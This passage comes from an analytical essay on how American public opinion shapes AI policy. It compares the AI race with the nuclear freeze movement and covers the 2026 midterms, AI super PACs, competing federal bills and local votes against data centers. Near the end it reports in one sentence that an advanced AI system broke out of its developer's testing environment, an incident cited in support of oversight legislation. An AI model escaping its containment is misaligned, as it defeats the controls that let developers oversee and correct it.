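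The estimates use only 15 yearly observations, so 4.3% is a rough figure. The main finding is more reliable, because the effect was nearly as large when Wlezien left out 1981 and 1982, the years of the biggest increases. The public reacted far less to spending on social programs, by 0.18 points for each 1% rise. People can only react to spending changes they know about, and Wlezien suggests that they hear less about social program budgets.

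His study covers how the public reacts to spending. Other political scientists have found that politicians also respond to the public, with defense budgets following public opinion in the United States and several other democracies.

### The nuclear freeze

The biggest protest movement against the arms race grew during President Ronald Reagan's military build-up, about when the thermostatic model would predict a backlash. *A Winter of Discontent* (Meyer, 1990) also links the movement's rise to changes in nuclear policy, which gave dissidents an opportunity. The movement's central demand was that the United States and the Soviet Union both stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons.

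It mattered that the proposed nuclear freeze applied to both the United States and the Soviet Union. Wittner's *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact* recounts that peace groups had been campaigning for an American moratorium when Randall Forsberg, a defense researcher, told them in 1979 that most Americans would support a bilateral one. Five polls in 1983 supported her claim, finding 72% in favor and 20% opposed on average. In 1982, freeze referendums covered about a third of the national electorate, and voters approved them in nine of ten states. Nearly a million people joined a rally in New York that year.

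But support depended on the freeze being even-handed. The Christian Science Monitor's *US public yes on freeze, no on Soviet advantage* describes a New York Times/CBS poll in which 72% supported a freeze at current levels, but only 30% would support one that gave the Soviets an advantage. So at least 42% of the public wanted a freeze only if the Soviets didn't gain from it. Reagan was appealing to them when he said a freeze would lock in American inferiority.

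Congress responded slowly. In August 1982 the House voted 204 to 202 to replace a freeze resolution with a milder text (Voteview, *97th Congress > House > Vote 590*). After the referendums and a new election, the House passed a freeze resolution by 278 to 149 in May 1983, but it allowed the United States to keep modernizing and deploying its weapons until it and the Soviet Union had ratified an agreement (Voteview, *98th Congress > House > Vote 83*). Mackay reports in *The nuclear freeze resolution* that both sides in the 42-hour debate considered the measure mainly symbolic. Reagan called an immediate freeze "fundamentally flawed" (Reagan Library, 1983), and the Republican Senate rejected a similar resolution.

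Three weeks after its freeze vote, the House backed the recommendations of the Scowcroft Commission, which included deploying the new MX missile. Reagan thanked both parties for their support in another statement (Reagan Library, 1983). Many members evidently saw no contradiction in voting for a freeze and then for a missile, or wanted to please voters on both sides.

### Whether the freeze moved Reagan

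Wittner argues that public pressure changed Reagan's policy. In April 1982, soon after senators announced a nuclear freeze resolution, Reagan began saying that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". The next year he told his secretary of state that if arms control remained an issue, he might propose to the Soviet leader that they eliminate all nuclear weapons. Reagan's former communications director, David Gergen, recalled that many in the administration saw the freeze as a grave threat to its defense program. Arms Control Association's *Freeze!*, a review of a book by the historian Henry Maar, describes internal memos that confirm officials were worried.

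The dates count against Wittner's argument. The movement dwindled after 1983, and Reagan easily won re-election in 1984 against a party that had endorsed the freeze. The major treaty of his presidency came in 1987, two years after Mikhail Gorbachev took power in Moscow. Wittner replies that Western peace activists had influenced Gorbachev, who said so himself. That is evidence that peace movements can have influence, but it is little evidence of American voters' power over their own president.

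Reagan's build-up may also have reassured the public. Los Angeles Times (1985) reports that the share of Americans who thought the Soviets were stronger in nuclear weapons fell from 41% in March 1982 to 24%, while the share who thought the United States was rose from 7% to 25%. People who felt less far behind had less reason to oppose an arms agreement, so the build-up that provoked the freeze movement may have made treaties easier to accept. Many Americans who liked the idea of a freeze distrusted the people promoting it. After the 1982 referendums, 39% agreed with Reagan's unsupported claim that foreign Communists had duped the movement's leaders, according to TIME.

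Knopf's *Activism and the Prevention of Nuclear War* (2018) takes a position between these two. It concludes that the freeze movement made the administration start talks earlier than it had intended, since Reagan had wanted to finish modernizing American weapons first. The movement also sped up work on the administration's own proposals. But once serious negotiations began, protest had little influence on the details. A statistical analysis of the Cold War in Knopf's *Domestic Sources of Preferences for Arms Cooperation* (1998) also found that protest was a significant source of American decisions to seek strategic arms talks.

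Knopf's narrower claim fits the evidence best because it explains both why Reagan's officials took the movement so seriously and why the movement never got its freeze. Governments can also adopt a demand to weaken the people making it. In 1981 Reagan offered to cancel new American missiles in Europe if the Soviets scrapped theirs. According to History News Network, a State Department official told the activist Mary Kaldor that the idea had come from protesters' banners. The administration wanted to blunt the protesters' criticism, but the 1987 treaty did eliminate those missiles.

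### How far the comparison with AI holds

Congress voted the money for every American nuclear missile, so voters who wanted fewer could press for a smaller budget. Private companies build the leading AI systems, mostly with money from investors and customers, so the public can turn against the pace of AI without slowing it. By Wlezien's measure, net support for faster AI in the Blue Rose Research poll was 2 − 57 = −55. For a defense program, a result like that would put pressure on the next year's budget. For AI, the government would first have to pass a rule that companies must follow, and discontent could keep building until it does. The 4.3% figure also doesn't carry over to AI investment, because taxpayers mostly don't fund it.

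AI also has everyday uses, which nuclear weapons did not. By 1984, surveys showed that Americans thought they could neither win nor survive a nuclear war, according to *Public mood*, an article in *Foreign Affairs*. A halt to AI could deprive people of better medical tools or cheaper software, a loss consumers would not have faced under a nuclear freeze. That may be one reason support for a temporary ban falls so far when people can choose safety standards instead. Supporters of an AI race can promise benefits even if China never becomes a threat.

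AI may also burden people more directly than nuclear weapons did, through lost jobs, higher electricity bills or a data center next door. Taxpayers across the country shared the cost of nuclear weapons, and the worst danger was a war that never came. The closest nuclear parallel is radioactive fallout from weapons tests. *From Activism to Apathy* describes how strontium-90 began to appear in wheat and milk in 1959. Knopf finds that protest against testing forced Eisenhower to give priority to a test ban, a more specific effect than the freeze had. The 1963 treaty ended American and Soviet tests in the atmosphere, but both countries kept testing underground and the arms race continued.

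Something similar could happen with AI. People angry about a data center want relief from noise or high bills, which a government can provide by moving the site or charging the company more. Those concessions would remove a reason to oppose the race without slowing it much. Job losses would be harder to address this way because they come from the use of AI itself.

Mistaken beliefs about who is ahead could last longer for AI than they did for missiles. A smaller share of Americans think China leads in AI (36%) than thought the Soviets led in missiles (47%), but satellites eventually let officials count Soviet launchers. There is no equivalent count for AI, because companies can keep their best models private and experts disagree about what benchmarks measure. Some of the people best placed to judge China's AI capabilities would also benefit from an alarming estimate, as was true of the Air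 Force and Soviet missiles in the 1950s.

Like support for the freeze, the cautious majority in AI polling shrinks when pollsters mention a rival's lead, though it seems to shrink less. Support for a freeze fell to 30% if the Soviets would gain an advantage, while the cautious answer still led by ten points in the Napolitan poll. That poll mentioned only a possible Chinese lead, which may account for some of the difference. Some people may also fear AI no matter who builds it, whereas few Americans in 1982 saw their own country's missiles as the main danger.

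A mutual limit on AI would need verification that the public trusts, which may be harder to achieve than it was for missiles. In 1985, 58% of Americans wanted absolute certainty that the Soviets were complying with any arms agreement. Satellites can photograph missile silos but can't show what a data center is computing. Negotiators would have to offer voters other proof, such as inspections or records of chip use.

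Knopf's findings also suggest that public pressure on AI may come at a bad time. Nuclear protesters had the most influence on getting governments to negotiate and the least on what the talks should limit. Washington and Beijing have already agreed to talk about AI, but what those talks should limit is still undecided. Knopf found that protesters could matter again after a deal, by helping a president win ratification in the Senate.

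## How public opinion reaches AI policy, and what stops it

Public opinion has affected where companies can build data centers more than how fast they can develop AI. In November 2026, voters opposed data centers in 40 of 41 local ballot contests, but Congress has still not passed a law on advanced AI. A town can settle a local project with one vote, whereas in a national election voters weigh AI against prices, health care and party loyalty. Politicians also use the rivalry with China to argue both for and against regulation, so the public's dislike of China doesn't consistently lead to more regulation or less.

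### What voters cared about in the midterms

On election day, Curi described the midterms as the first test of voter sentiment on the AI race (*Three questions that will define AI's political power*, 2026). Very few people voted mainly on AI. It came last in a post-election survey by the Republican polling firm Cygnal, with 1% saying it drove their vote (Mills, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*, 2026). In the *AP Voter Poll* (PBS News, 2026), about four in ten voters called the economy the most important issue facing the country, and about three in ten chose the state of democracy.

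But CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) found that data centers were a major factor for more than half of voters. Both results can be true if Cygnal counted only each voter's main reason, because a voter can have several major reasons. Voters in the Cygnal survey also put AI companies and data centers, alongside health insurers and drug companies, among the industries that Democrats should crack down on.

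Later in November, the Chicago Council asked Americans about priorities for the new Congress, and 46% called regulating AI very important (Smeltz and Dong 2026, *Affordability vs. Accountability*). That was far below the cost of living (69%) and health care (66%), but slightly above repealing tariffs on allies (40%). Many people want Congress to regulate AI but don't choose a candidate for that reason. In March, the Human Artistry Campaign had called AI "a vote-moving issue" in the poll report that Jones described, but the midterms gave that claim little support.

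China probably decided even fewer votes. In July, only 2% of Americans surveyed by the Chicago Council named the war with Iran as their most important voting issue, according to Smeltz and colleagues. A rivalry without fighting is unlikely to have mattered more than a war. However, most Americans thought the Iran war had raised the cost of living, which was their top issue. Competition with China could affect elections in the same indirect way, for instance if voters blamed AI for their electricity bills.

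*How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) credits anger over data centers with helping Democrats win control of Congress. Exit polls offer some support. Most voters who opposed a data center in their community backed Democrats, and in Ohio such voters helped return the Democrat Sherrod Brown to the Senate, according to CBS News (2026). But Democrats are more likely to oppose data centers, so the same pattern would appear even if the issue had changed nobody's vote. Most Republicans also opposed having one nearby, but they still voted mainly for Republicans, so for them party loyalty usually outweighed the issue.

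### What campaign money achieved

Super PACs are political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Those focused on AI spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, according to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. The money came from two opposing networks. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each. Public First, which has significant backing from Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards. (It is not the London consultancy of the same name.)

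The networks' biggest fight was a Democratic primary in New York City. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's law on advanced AI, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. Leading the Future's spending may have discouraged other politicians from writing such laws, but the candidate who won did not oppose them.

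Leading the Future did worse in the competitive general election where it spent the most. Two linked super PACs spent $4.8 million supporting Republican Darline Graham in South Carolina's Senate race, but she lost to Democrat Annie Andrews, who called her "Data Center Darline." The network launched in 2025 with about $100 million and had just over $20 million at the end of the election. Before the vote, OpenAI's Sam Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

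Super PACs can make their record look better by supporting candidates who are going to win anyway. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms, and why they say they didn’t* (White, 2026) shows how this worked for Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's main super PAC. Fairshake claimed a success rate of about 92%. It won all 74 races where its candidate was favored, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. Leading the Future also put most of its general election money into safe seats.

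*Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) reports that the side supported by crypto and AI super PACs lost nine of the twelve competitive races called by the day after the election. Much of that money came from crypto, so the count is weak evidence about AI alone. It was also a bad year for Republicans, and most of the Republicans supported by either AI network lost. Andrews's nickname for Graham suggests that a link to the industry had become a liability, but the results don't show whether the money caused any candidate to lose.

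### How a small group can defeat a majority

Suppose a member of Congress votes against an AI safety rule in a district where 65% of voters want more regulation, the national figure in the Annenberg survey. One in a hundred of those voters cares enough to decide on this issue alone, and half of that group would otherwise have supported the member. The member loses

0.65 × 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.3% of the vote

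Those votes go to the opponent, so the member's lead shrinks by twice the share of votes lost, or about 0.65 points. Few races are that close. If one in ten cared that much, the lead would shrink by 6.5 points, enough to unseat many members in competitive districts. Politicians therefore have more reason to fear a rise in the number of people who care that much about the issue than a rise in the number who support regulation.

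A few companies and investors, by contrast, could gain or lose billions of dollars from a single rule. They can pay lobbyists to track a bill line by line, long after most voters have stopped following it. They can also spend heavily on elections, and the $79 million comes to about $1.2 million per seat. The threat of such spending can influence lawmakers even if the money is never spent. White argues that much of the crypto super PACs' power in Congress came from lawmakers' fear of them, and that their losses have weakened that fear.

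American lawmaking also favors those who want to block legislation. A bill needs a majority in the House, usually 60 votes in the Senate, and either the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto. Companies can keep developing AI while Congress argues, so deadlock mostly helps those who want faster development. But the same obstacles hinder companies when they need a new law, as in their long campaign to override state AI laws.

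### The fight over state laws

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on the most advanced AI models, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The laws cover transparency, incident reporting and safety frameworks, which are developers' published plans for handling severe risks. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on such frameworks, even though the federal government has opposed state efforts to regulate these models.

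In 2025, Republican senators tried to stop states from regulating AI for ten years. According to Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues*, they tied the ban to federal broadband money, so states that wanted the money would have to comply. The Senate voted 99 to 1 that July to remove the ban. President Trump tried again in November, writing on social media that China would easily catch up in the AI race if the United States had 50 sets of state rules instead of one federal standard.

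The next proposals offered federal regulation in return for overriding state laws. The Great American AI Act, a draft from the spring of 2026, would have blocked state laws on AI model development for three years, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Part of it became the FRONTIER Act, which three Republicans and three Democrats introduced in July, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Rep. Obernolte's office. ARI objected in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that the bill still overrode state safeguards. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, describes a Senate draft from September that would have given AI companies a legal duty of care and let the government block unsafe models, but would also have overridden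 state laws.

Three major bills on advanced AI were before Congress by December, and none would override stronger state laws. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) call this "a remarkable shift in what’s politically acceptable" in *The strongest AI bills yet*.

The sponsors of the December bills are mostly Democrats, so the change may partly reflect who wrote the bills and not only the voters, who had just elected a Democratic Congress. The public doesn't clearly prefer state regulation. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center survey, 52% wanted the federal government to take the lead on AI rules. Many people would probably accept a strict national standard, but they have reason to oppose losing state rules if the federal ones are weak or don't exist.

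The argument about competition with China has so far not persuaded Congress to pass a law overriding state AI laws. It has worked better as a reason for delay, because it gives members of Congress a respectable way to oppose a popular rule. Jones describes competition with China as one of the main drivers of national AI policy, while companies argue for minimal restrictions.

### When the China argument supports regulation

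The three December bills would all create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models. The table shows how they differ, according to Hashim and colleagues.

| Bill | Sponsors | Main differences |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Rep. Lori Trahan | The least prescriptive, with no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Sen. Adam Schiff | Developers need approval before they release an advanced model |
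| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy | Government evaluators work inside AI companies, developers are liable for some unintended actions by their models, and the government could require limits on how fast capabilities grow |

Supporters of regulation can also appeal to the rivalry. In a statement that Rep. Trahan's office published with the July version of the FRONTIER Act, Erin Houchin, a Republican, said that innovation and guardrails were both needed "to stay ahead of our adversaries". On this view, American AI that escapes its developer's control or leaks to a rival is a weakness in the competition. Raja Krishnamoorthi, a Democrat, instead treated the technology itself as the danger. Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* reports that he told a hearing of the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party that neither American nor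 Chinese AI should be released until it was known to be safe.

Houchin's argument works best for rules that barely slow development, such as security requirements and incident reports. It is much harder to use for the SAFE AI Act's limits on how fast capabilities may grow. Those limits would be unilateral unless China accepted something similar, and opponents could easily point this out. MONITOR's approval requirement is less open to this objection because, as Hashim and colleagues note, it would in effect put the Trump administration's current approach into law. Republicans would have difficulty arguing that approval before release would let China win the race when a Republican president already practices it.

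The strictest proposals prompted by the rivalry target Chinese AI. On November 20, 2026, the Republican chairs of two House committees published a report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. The report names Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor as users, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026). Companies like the models because they work well, cost little and are easy to customize. The chairs warned that removing the models later would take years, and recommended keeping them out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure and building up American open models.

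Those recommendations restrict Chinese AI and promote American AI, so they are consistent with an AI race. Voters would barely notice a ban limited to federal contracts, but a general ban would raise costs for companies that built products on Chinese models.

### Data centers

Opposition to data centers is the clearest case of Americans refusing to accept a burden of the AI race. In early 2026, Annenberg found 49% opposed to a new data center in their area (31% strongly) and 21% in favor. YouGov found nearly two-thirds opposed in late August (*Nearly two-thirds of Americans oppose data center construction in their community*, 2026). In October, CNBC found 63% opposed and 13% in favor (quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Data Center Push Faces Voter Backlash*, 2026). Annenberg's figure is lower partly because 30% of its respondents were neutral. But among people who took a side, 70% were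 opposed in Annenberg's survey and 83% in CNBC's, so opposition has probably grown.

Many of these people object to data centers in general, not only to having one nearby. In the YouGov poll, 51% said new data centers were bad for the country and 20% said they were good. So at least one in ten Americans must oppose a local data center without thinking that data centers harm the country, but a larger number could hold both views.

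On November 3, voters approved 27 local measures that restricted data centers or expressed opposition to them, and rejected 13 that would have supported or eased construction. The only restrictive measure to fail was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a review requirement for data centers and other developments. According to *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026), ten states held such votes, and voters' concerns included electricity costs, local control and the speed of expansion.

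These results somewhat overstate national opposition, because towns are most likely to hold a vote where opponents have already organized. Some measures were only statements of opinion, so not all 40 defeats canceled a project. But Stanford law professor Nathaniel Persily said in the webinar Mills reported on that Democratic and Republican areas voted in much the same way, which is rare in American politics.

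State politicians have started to follow. Ruddock (2026) reports in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* that Gina Hinojosa, who won the race for governor of Texas, had called for a data center moratorium until the legislature could pass restrictions. James Talarico, the state's new US senator, wants to end a sales tax exemption for data centers that may cost Texas $3.3 billion. He has no vote on state taxes in that office, but the legislature could end the exemption. Hinojosa's defeated opponent, Greg Abbott, had also become more skeptical of data centers before the election, as had Pennsylvania's Democratic governor, Josh Shapiro. Andrew Mamo, an adviser to Democratic campaigns, took this as a sign of public pressure, though he had not seen either governor's private polls.

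### Whether China changes minds about data centers

Appeals to beating China don't seem to make people much more willing to live near a data center. MAGA supporters are among the voters most hostile to China. In the CNBC poll, 55% of them wanted companies to keep developing advanced AI while Congress works on regulations, but only 29% would support a data center within ten miles of their home. At least 26% therefore wanted development to continue but wouldn't support a data center nearby. The question didn't mention China.

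*One issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (Ramakrishnan and Sanders, 2026) quotes a Virginia Republican, Eriech Tapia, who thinks data centers help keep the United States competitive but worries about how much electricity they use. The share of Americans who were extremely or very concerned about AI's effect on the environment rose from 41% to 53% in a year. People like Tapia can accept the argument about China and still oppose a particular project, because the benefit of an American lead goes to the whole country and hardly depends on whether a data center is built in their town.

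Other national arguments have had similar trouble. Brent Buchanan, Cygnal's founder, told participants in focus groups that data centers support services such as GPS and Netflix. Some replied that these already worked fine and asked why more data centers were needed. To test the China argument fairly, pollsters could tell a random half of respondents about competition with China, then ask all of them about the same local project. Without such a test, the best evidence is the Navigator Research test described earlier, in which conditions on construction were much more popular than stopping it. Companies might therefore gain more support by paying for local power supplies than by talking about China.

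Local opposition will slow the race only if companies can't find other sites. Mamo noted that parts of the country want the economic development, so a project that one town rejects may move to another. Moving could still set back companies that are trying to build quickly. If more states withdrew tax breaks or imposed moratoriums, companies would have fewer places to go, and local opposition would begin to limit American AI developers' computing power.

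### Companies and public trust

AI companies can respond to public opinion without waiting for a law, because they need customers, staff and permission to build. Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that their super PACs were already changing tactics before the midterms in response to a bipartisan backlash. But companies can change tactics without changing their products. Nick Penniman, who runs the reform group Issue One, described some executives as asking for regulation while hoping there wouldn't be too much.

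Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argued that Anthropic's leaked draft of a federal bill was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make it harder to stop the release of a dangerous model than it is now. Anthropic then said that the bill's wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and would be rewritten, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Anthropic markets itself on safety, so it had a reputation to protect. But the pressure came mostly from specialists who had read the bill, and few ordinary customers would have known about it.

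Customers put less pressure on companies because most people who distrust American models still use them, as the survey of 15 countries showed. People who dislike AI can vote against a data center more easily than they can avoid software that their employer or bank has adopted. That may be one reason so much frustration is directed at data centers. In Buchanan's focus groups, people called them "soulless" places where "nobody actually works", and some wondered whether the centers would expand surveillance.

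### China's more enthusiastic public

Some American commentators worry that public opinion could cause the United States to lose the AI race to China. In a KPMG survey cited in the Lowy Institute's *The AI “enthusiasm” gap is a dangerous misnomer*, 69% of people in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its risks, compared with 35% of Americans. If enthusiasm leads people to adopt AI faster and accept more construction, Chinese companies would gain users, data and computing power while American companies faced disputes with town councils over construction.

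The Lowy Institute article objects that this comparison takes Chinese enthusiasm at face value. The Chinese state has built AI into daily life and has silenced or arrested people who criticized digital technology. The article also argues that the word "gap" implies Americans should catch up by giving up their own debate. Doing that would not remove the advantage Chinese companies get from open models, and it could damage American democracy.

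The objection about censorship is partly right. Some Chinese respondents may have been careful about what they told a pollster, and people who never hear about a technology's failures tend to like it more. But the 34-point difference is large, and many Chinese people could sincerely expect to benefit from AI. More importantly, public enthusiasm has not been decisive, since American companies have the best public models even though Americans have been skeptical for years.

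China's government has a more obvious advantage in construction because it doesn't need to win local referendums. It would keep that advantage even if its citizens became less enthusiastic about AI. Persuading Americans to like AI would help only if they then voted for data centers, and the responses of MAGA supporters in the CNBC poll show that wanting AI to advance is a poor guide to how people would vote. Open opposition also has some value for the companies, because they can learn that people object to noise or higher bills before the grievance grows, while there is still time to change a project.

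### Events that could change opinion quickly

A crisis over Taiwan would probably make Americans more hostile to China within weeks. The share calling China an enemy rose 13 points in the year to spring 2023, a period that included the surveillance balloon incident. A Chinese attack on Taiwan would be far more serious than the balloon and would strengthen support for chip bans and military AI. It might also disrupt the supply of advanced chips that American companies need, which could leave the country less able to race even as the public wanted to race faster. A crisis that stopped short of war could have a more mixed effect. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 brought the superpowers close to war, and they signed a nuclear test ban treaty a year later.

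A Chinese breakthrough in AI would push US policy toward faster development, but probably more through leaders than through public demand. Sputnik seems to have alarmed Washington more than the rest of the country, and many Americans responded to DeepSeek's chatbot by downloading it. But the warning in the Gingrich poll raised support for rapid development by 14 points, which suggests how much a president might raise it by citing a real event. If China used a superior system in a damaging cyberattack, the effect would likely be much larger.

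There is better evidence that a serious AI accident would increase demand for regulation, because smaller incidents have already moved officials. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) describes a remarkable shift in the Trump administration's statements and actions after Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with an unprecedented ability to find and exploit security flaws, in April 2026. Officials had spent the previous months dismissing AI's national security risks. In July, an advanced AI system broke out of its developer's testing environment, and Houchin cited the incident that week in support of the FRONTIER Act. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a forum post, reports that the bill went from draft to introduction in only seven weeks and that skepticism about AI oversight fell sharply the week of the incident.

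These cases show how quickly politicians can react, but they don't show a change in public opinion. An accident that killed people or shut down a hospital system would bring AI regulation the public attention it has lacked, but its effect would depend on whom people blamed. If an American company's system caused the harm, voters would have a reason to slow American AI. If the system were Chinese, or if officials blamed China, many of the same voters might want the United States to move faster.

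Mass job losses would turn more people against AI companies, and the China argument would be least useful in that situation. Annenberg found that 41% of employed Americans, including 50% of Democrats and 32% of Republicans, were worried about losing their job or some of their hours because of AI. Mamo described intense fear among young union members in Michigan. An American lead over China offers little to someone who has lost their job, much as the promise of beating China in trade lost its appeal when people faced higher prices.

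Workers' anger might not slow AI development. Mamo admitted that politicians don't have strong answers yet. He mentioned retraining and rules on layoffs, but both would leave companies free to build more capable systems. Job losses could also come gradually, and it is hard to prove that automation caused a particular layoff. But the economy already decides votes more often than any other issue, so if unemployment rose sharply and people blamed AI, candidates wouldn't need to persuade voters to care about a new subject.
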